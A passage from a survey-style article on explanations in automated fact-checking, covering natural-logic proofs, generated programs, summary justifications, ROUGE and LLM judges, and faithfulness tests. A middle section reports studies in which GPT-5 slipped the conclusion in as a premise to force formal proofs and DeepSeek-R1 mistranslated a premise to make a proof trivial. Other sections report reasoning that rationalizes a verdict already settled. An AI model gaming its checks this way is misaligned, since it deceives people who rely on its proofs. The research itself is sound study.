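Generating proofs did not lower accuracy on FEVER. ProoFVer's best version got 79.5% of the test labels right, and an ordinary classifier using the same retrieval method got 79.2%.

ProoFVer was 81.7% accurate on Symmetric FEVER, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on the wording of the claim alone, compared with 68.5% for the next best model. The gap nearly disappeared after the researchers trained all the models further on similar examples (85.9% versus 85.5%). But this extra training lowered ProoFVer's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by less than three points, and that of the other two models by more than nine. Superfluous evidence also changed fewer of ProoFVer's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, about 6% compared with 9% to 12% for the other systems.

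Krishna and colleagues tested the explanations by asking 15 researchers and data scientists to predict ProoFVer's verdicts. For some claims, participants saw the proof, with its operators in plain English, and the sentences it drew on; for others, they saw all five retrieved sentences and no proof. They predicted correctly 81.7% of the time with the proofs and 69.4% without them. For "not enough information", the proofs made almost no difference (66.7% versus 65%), partly because participants filled gaps with their own knowledge.

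This shows that people can follow the proofs without training in natural logic. But a step described as a contradiction nearly reveals the verdict, and participants with a proof also had less irrelevant text to read. The study measures simulatability, and a proof could score well on that regardless of what led the language model to write its steps.

FEVER's claims are also simpler than most political ones. Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024) found in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* that systems trained on natural-logic proofs did not transfer well to other subjects. Their method, which uses a general-purpose language model with no training on such proofs, beat those systems on every dataset of real-world claims they tried.

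### Programs written by language models

Some claims need several facts in sequence, which a phrase-by-phrase comparison handles badly. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, introduced ProgramFC, in which a language model writes a short program for each claim. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program runs like this:

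| Step | Function | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | Cameron was born in Canada | True |
| 2 | Question | Who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify | Nolan was born in Canada | False |
| 4 | Predict | Are steps 1 and 3 both true? | False |

Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produced the programs after seeing 20 examples. A smaller language model, FLAN-T5, carried out the "Verify" and "Question" steps, and the last step is plain logic. Pan and colleagues contrast this method with post-hoc explanation because the program guides the prediction.

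They tested ProgramFC on HOVER, whose claims need facts from two, three or four sources and are either true or false. These are the F1 scores when the right evidence was supplied:

| System | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 alone | 73.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 |
| ProgramFC | 75.7 | 68.5 | 66.8 |

The more facts a claim needed, the more the program helped. People examined 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong. For four-fact claims, 77% of the errors came from a faulty program, usually one with the wrong structure. For two-fact claims, 71% of the errors occurred because FLAN-T5 gave a wrong answer, even though the program was correct.

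A careful reader can catch a faulty program by comparing it with the claim. A wrong answer inside a step is harder to catch, because "Verify" is a small fact-checking model that returns a label without reasons. Pan and colleagues also ran ProgramFC without evidence, so FLAN-T5 relied only on what it had learned in training. The program looks the same with or without evidence. The full system generates five programs per claim and takes a majority vote, so each program accounts for only one of the five votes.

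Hao and Wu's graph programs are a successor from 2025. *DARE* (2026) lists three weaknesses of such programs: they call for relations that the graph doesn't have, they follow a single path without correcting themselves, and they give too much weight to supporting evidence. DARE uses several language-model agents that retrieve evidence, argue for and against the claim, and decide whether to look further. With a model of 8 billion parameters, it reached 88.1% accuracy and matched or beat program-writing systems based on the much larger GPT-4o. A reader could rerun a program's logic by hand, but can't do the same with the agents' weighing of the evidence.

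VeriFin, described by Kekatos and colleagues, instead relies more on logic. It checks financial claims against companies' filings and passes the arithmetic to a solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

Even a valid derivation can support a misleading claim. If the only known fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs will rise by 10% for either France or some other European countries. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, point out that readers will think a rise for other countries is possible, which the known fact doesn't support. They doubt that showing users the derivation would help, because many won't inspect it and the problem lies in what the claim implies.

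### Can a proof be fitted to a verdict?

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer "faithful by construction". This is true of the last step, because anyone can run the automaton on the operators and get the same verdict. But the proof doesn't show why the neural network chose those phrases and operators.

In the Halvik example, the model predicts "refuted" because it mistakes the year the library opened for the year it closed. Here are two proofs that a system like ProoFVer could write, leaving out the step for "Halvik":

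| Proof | Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed its public library | public library opened | Equivalence |
| A | in 2019 | in 1921 | Alternation |
| B | closed its public library in 2019 | has lent books every year since | Alternation |

Both proofs end in "refuted". Proof A exposes the confusion, because it treats "closed" and "opened" as equivalent. This would be an advantage over a fluent summary, but the language model processes the entire claim and evidence before it writes the first step. The mismatched years could lead it towards "refuted", and it could then write proof B because that is what a proof of "refuted" usually looks like. Proof B would then be valid and give a good reason for the verdict, but not the reason the model reached it.

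ProoFVer could realistically settle on a verdict before it generates a proof, because nothing in its training discourages this. FEVER doesn't come with proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically. They assigned operators where word lists and databases allowed it, then discarded any sequence that didn't lead to the known label. To choose among the rest, they used the label again, along with records of how annotators had written the claim. For example, if an annotator had paraphrased a phrase, the operator was equivalence for a supported claim, alternation for a refuted one and independence for one without enough information. The model therefore learned from proofs that had been fitted to verdicts, although it doesn't receive the label when it checks a new claim.

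*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023), a successor to ProoFVer, does some of this fitting openly. It chooses each operator by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about one pair of phrases, such as whether one paraphrases the other. The model receives only that pair, so the rest of the claim can't influence its answer. But there are many ways to divide a claim into phrases, and each gives a different proof. QA-NatVer scores each proof by adding the average probability of its operators to the probability that the model assigns to the proof's verdict when given the whole claim and evidence. It then picks the proof with the highest score.

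Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proof ends in "not enough information" and another in "refuted":

| Verdict of the proof | Average probability of its operators | Probability of its verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Refuted | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

QA-NatVer would choose the second proof, although its steps are less probable, because the model's direct judgment already favours "refuted". The automaton then derives "refuted" from that proof, and nothing shows the reader that the first proof existed. In a case like this, the proof leaves out the direct judgment that led to its selection, although Aly and colleagues describe natural-logic proof systems as "faithful by design".

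ProoFVer's results on Symmetric FEVER are evidence against this worry. If the model merely guessed verdicts from the wording of claims and then wrote proofs to match, it should have done as badly as the classifiers did. Its 13-point lead suggests that having to align the claim with the evidence does constrain it. This rules out only one crude kind of fitting, though. A model can still use the evidence in a different way from the one its proof describes, as the Halvik model does with proof B.

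In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested more directly whether language models bend proofs towards a given answer. They gave 303 logic problems in English to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem's premises and conclusion into Lean, a formal language, and prove the answer. Lean checks that the proof is valid, but not that the translation matches the English.

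In some runs, the researchers told the models which answer to prove, trying both answers for every problem. A faithful translation shouldn't allow proofs of both. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. On one of the two datasets, which had 203 problems, the models proved both answers for only 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and the prompt. At most four remained after the researchers excluded faulty problems.

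The results were worse when the models first wrote a translation and then had to prove the conclusion without changing that translation. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 cases over 909 runs. In more than half of these cases, the added premise was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added anything, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise from the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion, and wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the proof trivial. Another language model that checked the translations missed the error.

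These rates come from logic exercises and may not carry over to fact-checking. ProoFVer has to copy its phrases, so it can't add a premise, but it can choose an operator that suits the verdict, which is much like a convenient mistranslation.

How easily a network can fit its proof to a verdict depends on what input it has when it writes each step. ProoFVer's language model has the claim and all the retrieved evidence. In ProgramFC, Codex writes the program from the claim alone, before the system retrieves any evidence, and "Verify" receives one small claim at a time. Codex may still have learned the answer in training, and FLAN-T5 may still answer a step for a bad reason, but neither can easily fit the whole program to a verdict based on the evidence.

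Editing the evidence can also help to distinguish a proof that shows how the model reached its verdict from one fitted to the verdict afterward. Suppose the Halvik model writes proof B, and an engineer then changes 1921 to 2019 in the evidence but leaves the words about lending books alone. Proof B doesn't mention the year, so it should still hold. If the model now writes a different proof that ends in "supported", the year affected the original verdict in a way that proof B did not show.

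## How are written summaries produced as justifications?

A written summary is easier to read than a natural-logic proof but harder to check, because it doesn't have to copy its phrases from the claim and the evidence or label every step. The first systems shortened a long text about a claim. Newer ones write the justification from evidence documents, or from the claim alone.

### Selecting sentences from a journalist's article

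PolitiFact publishes each rating with an article that sets out the evidence and reasoning in its body, called the ruling comments, and ends with a summary of about four sentences. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained a model to shorten the ruling comments, which average 39 sentences in the LIAR-PLUS dataset they used. They removed the summary from each article and kept it as the reference justification.

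Their method is extractive and has three steps:

1. For each training article, a program picks the four sentences of the ruling comments whose wording is closest to the reference. These are called the oracle sentences.
2. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, receives the claim and the ruling comments and learns to predict which sentences are in the oracle.
3. For other articles, the model scores every sentence and outputs the top four as the justification.

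A separate DistilBERT model receives the same text and predicts one of PolitiFact's six ratings. The two models have only their input in common.

The researchers also trained a joint model to select sentences and predict the rating. One layer mixes the internal vectors for the two tasks, and training minimizes a weighted sum of both errors, so information that helps predict the rating can influence which sentences the model selects. But the model still predicts the rating from the whole article, not from the four sentences it selects.

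### What ROUGE measures

Atanasova and colleagues scored the justifications with ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a justification shares with a reference text, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each score combines the share of the justification that matches the reference and the share of the reference that the justification covers, and 100 is a perfect match.

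Suppose a journalist's summary of the Halvik case reads "The library has lent books every year since 1921, so it did not close." Here are two possible machine summaries:

| Machine summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The library has lent books every year since 1921, so it did close. | 96 | 88 |
| Borrowing never stopped after Halvik's branch opened. | 0 | 0 |

The first summary reverses the conclusion and scores almost perfectly. The second gets the conclusion right in different words and scores zero.

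ROUGE also compares only the machine's text with the journalist's. If one model writes the summary and a separate model predicts the rating, replacing the predicted ratings with random guesses wouldn't change any ROUGE score.

These are the scores on the test set:

| How the sentences were chosen | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-4: the first four sentences of the article | 28.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 |
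| Joint model | 35.1 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
| Model trained for explanation alone | 35.7 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| Oracle | 43.6 | 22.2 | 39.3 |

Lead-4 is a baseline that needs no training. The oracle uses the reference to choose its sentences, so its score is roughly the highest a system could get by copying four sentences. Both trained models score about halfway between the two on ROUGE-1. They were trained on oracle sentences that the researchers chose by ROUGE-2, so they learned to match the journalist's wording and were then scored on that match.

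### Did joint training help?

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that joint training improves both the verdicts and the explanations. Eldifrawi and colleagues say that in the same experiment, the joint model did worse at summarizing but included more of the essential details. Both descriptions are accurate, because whether the explanations improved depends on the measure used.

Joint training slightly lowered ROUGE, as the table above shows, and slightly improved the verdicts, raising macro F1 over the six ratings from 0.313 to 0.323. Both scores are low for models that had the journalist's finished article as input. A model trained on the journalist's short summary instead of the full article reached 0.443.

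Three people also ranked the explanations for 40 claims, with ties allowed. In a separate task, pairs of people read an explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false.

| Measure | Explanation alone | Joint | Journalist's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of important points (average rank, lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Non-redundancy (average rank) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
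| Non-contradiction (average rank) | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Overall quality (average rank) | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Both readers inferred the correct verdict | 24% | 30% | 40% |

The joint model did better on coverage, overall quality and conveying the verdict, but slightly worse on redundancy and contradiction. These results are weak evidence because the rankers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.32 for overall quality and −0.1 for contradiction. One of the three rankers preferred the separately trained model overall.

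One example suggests why ROUGE and the human rankings differ. The claim was that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. PolitiFact's summary and the sentences from the model trained only for explanation mostly restated what the politician had said. Only the joint model's explanation included the figure needed to check the claim, which was that 699,924 trial modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled. Its ROUGE score was still lower than that of the explanation-only model.

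### Health claims in new words

Copied sentences keep the source's vocabulary, which is a problem when the source is medical. Kotonya and Toni therefore used abstractive summaries for the claims in their PUBHEALTH dataset (*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, 2020).

The summarizer is based on BERT and combines extractive and abstractive summarization. It had already been trained on news articles and was then trained further on fact-checks and news stories, with the claim and the article's sentences as input. For this further training, one version used PUBHEALTH and another used the same number of articles on other subjects.

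A separate classifier predicts the verdict from the claim and the five article sentences most similar to it. The summarizer receives the whole article, so a justification can rest on a sentence that the classifier never received.

The version trained on health articles had an average ROUGE-1 score of 32.3, compared with 31.4 for the version trained on other subjects, 29.0 for the first three sentences of the article and 39.2 for an oracle. One claim in the test set was that Obamacare requires patients aged 76 and over to be admitted to hospital by their own doctor for Medicare to cover them. Despite its lower average score, the version trained on other subjects correctly wrote that nothing in the law requires this. The health version wrote about a deductible and then added "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

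Some of the reference explanations in PUBHEALTH don't justify the verdict. More than a third of the dataset's claims are headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true. For these claims, the explanation is the summary of the news story. One headline is about families telling US lawmakers of deaths from the drug heparin, and its explanation describes what a witness said but gives no reason to think the report is accurate.

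#### Three kinds of coherence

Kotonya and Toni considered ROUGE an incomplete measure of quality, so they defined three properties in terms of entailment:

- *Strong global coherence* means that every sentence of the explanation entails the claim.
- *Weak global coherence* means that no sentence contradicts the claim.
- *Local coherence* means that no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

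A good explanation of why a claim is false should contradict the claim, so the definitions of global coherence need an adjustment for false claims. Kotonya and Toni count such contradictions as neutral. A sound refutation can then have weak global coherence, but it can't have strong global coherence, because neither these neutral sentences nor background sentences entail the claim.

Five people judged explanations for 25 claims, and three entailment models checked explanations for the whole test set. The table shows the percentage of explanations with each property. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

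| Explanations | Weak global, people | Weak global, models | Local, people | Local, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' | 98.4 | 76–88 | 65.6 | 52–55 |
| Summarizer trained on other subjects | 88.8 | 76–89 | 58.1 | 48–51 |
| Summarizer trained on health | 76.8 | 76–90 | 59.3 | 60–65 |

People's figures for strong global coherence were between 54% and 77%, while the models' were all below 9%. Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment models can approximate human judgments of the other two properties, but they call for a larger study.

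The percentages are fairly close, but the models rank the explanations differently from people. People rated the journalists' explanations highest for local coherence, while all three models scored the health summarizer's highest. On weak global coherence, people's ratings were 22 points lower for the health summarizer than for the journalists, but the models' scores were almost the same for both. A developer who used these models to choose between two summarizers could easily pick the worse one.

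Like ROUGE, the three properties apply to the text alone. Their formal definitions don't include the predicted verdict, so an explanation can have all three even when the classifier's label is wrong.

#### Editing extracted sentences

Sentences taken from different parts of an article often don't read well together. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, tried to fix this without training a new summarizer. Their program picks a random phrase and deletes it, moves it or inserts a word before it. It scores the result for fluency, length, similarity in meaning to the original and number of names kept, and accepts the edit if the score compares well enough with the previous one. After many steps, the text goes through a grammar checker and a paraphrasing model.

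Editing raised the explanations' Flesch scores, where higher means easier to read, from 59 to 66 on LIAR-PLUS and from 49 to 61 on PUBHEALTH. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. Jolly and colleagues expected a small fall because ROUGE doesn't count synonyms as matches, and they used the ROUGE scores only to check that the edits had kept most of the content. Two people compared the fluency of 40 pairs from each dataset. Both usually preferred the edited versions on PUBHEALTH, but they disagreed about LIAR-PLUS.

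Editing can also damage the reasoning. One article explained that COVID-19 deaths had fallen from the previous week but remained at the epidemic threshold and were likely to rise. The edited explanation said that an article from the previous week said deaths had decreased, "but that's what the latest CDC statement says". It kept the point that death rates don't define an epidemic, but it left out the threshold and the likely rise, which were the other reason for calling the claim false. The editing also moved a mention of Facebook, so the text referred to the CDC's page "on Facebook".

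### The missing article

All three systems can make published fact-checks shorter and easier to read, but they can't handle a new claim because they need a journalist's finished article as input.

Relying on finished articles also affects the verdicts. A model that predicts "false" from an article explaining why a claim is false has classified the journalist's conclusion. LIAR-PLUS omits sentences with words that give away the rating, but it keeps the reasoning behind the rating. Atanasova and colleagues called generating explanations from web pages an obvious next step.

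Other researchers were already trying to work without the article. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), a system called QABriefer breaks a claim into questions, searches the web and writes answers. These answers form a brief for a person who then decides the verdict, so the brief doesn't have to explain a model's decision.

JustiLM, described in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, generates the justification from retrieved evidence documents. Its developers used journalists' articles only as an extra training signal. Once trained, such a system can write a justification for a new claim, although it learned what a justification should look like from old articles.

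### Summaries written from evidence

In 2020, Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash retrieved Wikipedia evidence for FEVER claims and gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, a few examples of how to summarize evidence with respect to a claim. GPT-3 then generated the explanations for e-FEVER, a dataset of 67,687 claims. For almost a fifth of the training claims, it produced a standard "null" explanation to indicate insufficient evidence. A separate model predicted the verdicts.

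Brand, Roitero and colleagues (2021) objected in *E-BART* that a system with separate models for the verdict and the explanation doesn't describe its own decision process. They trained one model on e-FEVER to produce both. It writes the explanation, then runs the finished text back through the part of the network that wrote it and predicts the verdict from the output. The verdict can therefore depend on the explanation as well as on the claim and evidence.

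They compared this joint model with two separate models of the same design, using only claims without null explanations:

| Measure | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| ROUGE-1 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| Verdict matches the one inferred from the explanation | 86.8% | 85.8% |

For the last row, a third model, trained on e-FEVER's explanations, predicted a verdict from the claim and the explanation. The joint model's explanations agreed slightly more often with its own verdicts. But joint training changed both ROUGE and verdict quality in the opposite direction from Atanasova and colleagues' experiment. The differences are too small for either experiment to show that joint training reliably helps or harms ROUGE or verdict quality.

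E-BART's ROUGE scores are high because the reference summaries came from GPT-3 rather than journalists, so the scores measure how well E-BART imitates GPT-3. A verdict and explanation that are predicted jointly can still contradict each other. For the claim that CBS aired the series *The Millers*, E-BART correctly predicted "supported". Its explanation was that the series aired on CBS but that the evidence "does not say whether it was the network that aired it".

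### Summarizing what mattered to the model

Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) tied the summary more directly to the verdict model in *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*. They used PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations also used to test DTCA, and needed no reference explanations for training.

1. A neural network predicts from a conversation whether a rumour is true, false or unverified.
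2. Integrated gradients or Shapley values score how much each post contributed to that prediction.
3. The system keeps the posts that pushed towards the prediction, or only the most important of them.
4. A summarizer trained on opinions in tweets turns these posts into a short text.

This brings the summary closer to an account of the model's reasons, because it should include only posts that affected the prediction. The summarizer can still misrepresent the posts or connect them in a way the first network did not.

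To test the summaries, the researchers gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT each claim with its explanation and asked which verdict the explanation supported, if any. These are the results for 1,233 conversations, using integrated gradients where post scores were needed:

| Explanation | No verdict | Different verdict from the model's | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important post | 67% | 21% | 11% |
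| The post most similar to the claim | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Summary of the whole conversation | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Summary of the more important half of the kept posts | 22% | 46% | 30% |

Bilal and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if it agrees with the model's predicted verdict (the last column). Such agreement doesn't show that the explanation gives the model's reasons. Even by this standard, the summaries did poorly. Among those that supported any of the three possible verdicts, about 40% supported the model's. The figure was 37% for summaries of the whole conversation, which don't use the model at all.

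The summaries of important posts supported some verdict more often than the whole-conversation summaries did. The difference may be partly due to the summarizer, since the whole-conversation summaries came from one trained on news articles.

The number of posts included in a summary can also change the apparent verdict. The model predicted "unverified" for a claim about a soldier's death in Ottawa. The summary of the top half of the important posts also suggested "unverified", but the summary of the top quarter suggested "false".

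### One language model for verdict and justification

Many recent systems have a single language model write both the verdict and the justification. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, to do this using claims from fact-checking sites and explanations written by people. They gave the model no evidence in the main experiments.

1. They train the model to answer a claim with a verdict followed by an explanation.
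2. They compare its verdicts with those of the original LLaMA-2 and collect the claims where training corrected a mistake or introduced one.
3. From these claims they compute steering vectors, which are directions in the network's internal values. Pushing the values along or away from such a direction changes what the model writes. They choose the direction that most increases the probability of the correct verdict.
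4. They remove stretches of the explanation whose internal values point away from the chosen direction, treating them as noise.

On the RAW-FC dataset, REFLEX's steering step raised macro F1 from 60.6 to 65.0 and needed 465 examples. L-Defense, which uses retrieved evidence and 32,240 explanations written by ChatGPT, scored 61.2.

Training on explanations made a much bigger difference than steering. LLaMA-2 had an F1 of 26.4 when trained on verdicts alone, without evidence, and 60.6 when it also learned to write explanations. Qwen-3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, scored 41.7 and 58.4. Explanations evidently help in training, even though the model writes its verdict first, so the explanation that follows can't affect that verdict.

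Kong and colleagues found that evidence often added noise, but not always. On RAW-FC, Qwen-3 did better with evidence alone (63.2) than with explanations alone. On AVeriTeC, whose explanations refer to evidence, the researchers supplied the evidence, and Qwen-3 scored 88.2 with steering and 88.0 without steering. A model without evidence also can't check a claim about something that happened after its training, and its justification can't point to a source that a reader could open. The researchers acknowledge that the model's knowledge may become outdated.

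Some language models don't produce the verdict and explanation in a fixed order. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in any order, so parts of the justification can appear before or after the verdict. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a justification from any of these models reflects how the model reached its verdict.

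### Language models as judges

Without a reference explanation, ROUGE can't be calculated. Many researchers now ask another language model to rate the text. Kong and colleagues had ChatGPT score explanations on four qualities. "Misleadingness" is how far the explanation conflicts with the claim's label, and "soundness" is whether it is logical and well grounded. These are the average scores on RAW-FC:

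| Explanations from | Misleadingness (lower is better) | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given the correct verdict | 1.52 | 4.46 | 4.73 | 4.72 |
| L-Defense, ChatGPT version | 1.91 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| REFLEX | 1.79 | 4.88 | 4.83 | 4.80 |

Kong and colleagues intended the first row, where the writer was given the correct verdict, as an upper limit. REFLEX had no evidence and its verdicts were often wrong, but it scored better on every quality except misleadingness. Since the judge rated REFLEX's explanations as more informative and better grounded, it was probably responding largely to how the text reads. Kong and colleagues use "faithful" for explanations that agree with the verdict and the surrounding context, so none of these scores measures whether an explanation reflects what determined the verdict.

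Language models' judgments of individual explanations also differ from people's. Bilal and colleagues had two doctoral students repeat ChatGPT's task for 50 conversations. The students agreed with each other 82% of the time on whether an explanation supported any verdict, and 88% of the time on which verdict it supported. ChatGPT's answers matched theirs 69% and 68% of the time, respectively, and GPT-4's matched 63% and 80% of the time. ChatGPT tended to accept irrelevant explanations, while GPT-4 tended to reject useful ones, so changing the judge could change which system looks best.

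*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a stricter score for justifications of answers to mathematical and factual questions. The score measures whether a justification helps a rater tell correct answers from wrong ones. A system would score badly if its justifications were as persuasive for wrong answers as for correct ones. Human raters and language models agreed closely in the study. Researchers could score a fact-checking system in the same way if they included its wrong verdicts in the test.

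The organizers of the 2026 CheckThat! competition also chose measures that don't use a reference, because they wanted to know how useful the output is to professional fact-checkers. In their article-writing task, competitors produce a full article with background on the claim, a discussion of the evidence with citations, and a conclusion. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) reports that articles by language models are considerably worse than those by experts, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence to the verdict. Competitors don't need a finished article as input, but they are given the verdict, so someone still has to check the claim first.

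## Does a written justification report how the verdict was reached?

A written justification can't report how the verdict was reached when a separate summarizer writes it, as in Kotonya and Toni's system for health claims, because the summarizer has no information about how the other network produced the verdict.

Training one model to predict the label and write the justification connects the two tasks only loosely. They share some parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), but training usually scores the label and the text separately. In the Halvik example, the shared layers could encode both the year 1921 and the fact that the library kept lending books. The part that predicts the label could use the year while the part that writes the justification uses the fact about lending, and both would score well.

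A language model that generates a verdict and then the reasons for it uses the same parameters for both. While generating the reasons, it has access to the internal values that led to the verdict. But it can also generate reasons that suit the verdict without using those values, which researchers call rationalization, and the text may look the same either way.

### Reasons written before the verdict

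Asking a model for its reasons before its verdict helps only if the answer isn't already set. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could often be read from its internal values before it began its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many language models write before they answer. The researchers found a direction in those values that separated one answer from the other. When they shifted the values along this direction, the model changed its answer and wrote reasoning to match. Some of this reasoning started from false premises, some drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises, and a good deal had both faults.

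*Reasoning or Rationalization?* found something similar in fact-checking. It tested a diffusion model, which can fill in its output in any order. The model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when instructed to write the justification first. Forcing it to delay the verdict lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because the growing justification overrode verdicts that had been correct.

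The justification could influence the verdict. Accuracy was 97.1% when the researchers supplied correct justifications and 57.3% when they supplied justifications written for wrong verdicts. In normal use, though, the verdict came too early for the finished justification to have produced it.

### "Faithful" to the evidence

Many papers that promise faithful fact-checking explanations don't examine any of this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, define faithfulness in a footnote as factual consistency between the explanation and the evidence. They found that 80% of the explanations ChatGPT wrote without examples contained invented details, and they tried to reduce this with a debate between copies of a language model:

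1. One copy writes an explanation.
2. Two "debaters" look for errors in it, one with a list of error types and one without.
3. Each debater reads the other's feedback and revises its own. A "judge" stops the debate when the two agree.
4. A "refiner" rewrites the explanation using the feedback.

GPT-4 Turbo scored the results from 1 to 5 in four slightly different ways, and people checked 20 explanations from each method for errors:

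| Method | GPT-4 Turbo's scores | Explanations people found consistent | Errors people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.70–4.92 | 20% | 25 |
| Reasoning before the explanation | 4.76–4.96 | 5% | 42 |
| One model revising its own text | 4.70–4.89 | 20% | 32 |
| Debate | 4.82–4.99 | 30% | 17 |

The debate produced six consistent explanations out of 20, slightly more than the plain prompt's four. The automatic scores were nearly the same across methods, and their correlation with people's judgments was at most 0.15.

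None of these measurements shows how a model reached its verdict, and the debate could even make an explanation less faithful to that process. Suppose the Halvik model wrote "The library closed in 1921, not in 2019", and this was its real reason for the verdict. The debaters would find that the evidence gives 1921 as the opening year, and the refiner would probably write instead that the library has lent books since then. The revised explanation would be true, but it would no longer contain the only visible sign that the model had mistaken the opening year for the closing year.

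*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's explanations with an outside standard. Patil trained simple classifiers to find words that point towards or away from a label, then looked for those words in the explanations. Explanations of correct predictions mentioned more of the supporting words, and explanations of wrong ones mentioned more of the contradicting words. However, the words that mattered to the classifiers may not have mattered to DeepSeek-R1. On news articles, its accuracy was 84.8% when the supporting words were deleted, only slightly below the 85.4% when random words were deleted.

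### Inserting a word

A test of faithfulness has to change something and observe how the model responds. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two such tests for written explanations. One inserts a word that changes the prediction and checks whether the new explanation mentions that word.

Here is how it might go with the Halvik claim:

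1. The claim is "Halvik closed its public library in 2019", and the model predicts "refuted".
2. A program inserts words in various places until the verdict changes. With "Halvik closed its *old* public library in 2019", the model predicts "not enough information".
3. The model writes an explanation for the new verdict.
4. If the explanation is "The evidence does not mention a closure", it fails, because "old" changed the verdict and the explanation leaves it out. "The evidence does not say whether Halvik had an old library" would pass.

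In one case, the model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and called the relation neutral. When "suit" was changed to "blue suit", the model reasonably predicted a contradiction, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the suit's color.

Atanasova and colleagues inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words chosen by a language model trained to fill in text that fits a target label. They searched the explanations for exact matches to the inserted words, then checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanation that paraphrased them.

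The test can fail an accurate explanation. An inserted word might change the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text, and the explanation might correctly describe that part without mentioning the word. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare. The test can also be too lenient, since an explanation that repeats the whole claim always mentions the inserted word.

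A later version of the test, by Noah Siegel and colleagues, deals with the repetition problem by also counting insertions that had no effect. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a form of it called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether a word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose that 20 of 100 inserted words change the verdict:

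| Model | Mentions, of the 20 words that mattered | Mentions, of the 80 that didn't | Original test | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 50% pass | 0.42 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 50% pass | 0 |

Model B mentions half of all inserted words whether they matter or not, so its explanations don't show which ones matter. The original test doesn't distinguish it from model A.

### Rebuilding the input

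The other test by Atanasova and colleagues turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input. If those reasons were enough for the prediction, the model should make the same prediction again.

One justification might be "The library has lent books every year since it opened, so it did not close in 2019." The test uses the first half as the evidence for checking the claim that the library closed in 2019. The Halvik model compares years, but the only year it now has is 2019. If it switches to "not enough information", the stated reason wasn't sufficient and the test has detected the mismatch. But if the justification says "every year since 1921", as in the original example, the rebuilt evidence contains the year the model actually uses. The model then predicts "refuted" again, and the unfaithful explanation passes the test.

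The researchers could automate this only where explanations follow a regular pattern. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, and ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. The insertion test also covered CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions. The table shows the share of all test cases in which each test found an unfaithful explanation, with ranges across four model designs.

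| Dataset | Inserted words | Rebuilt input |
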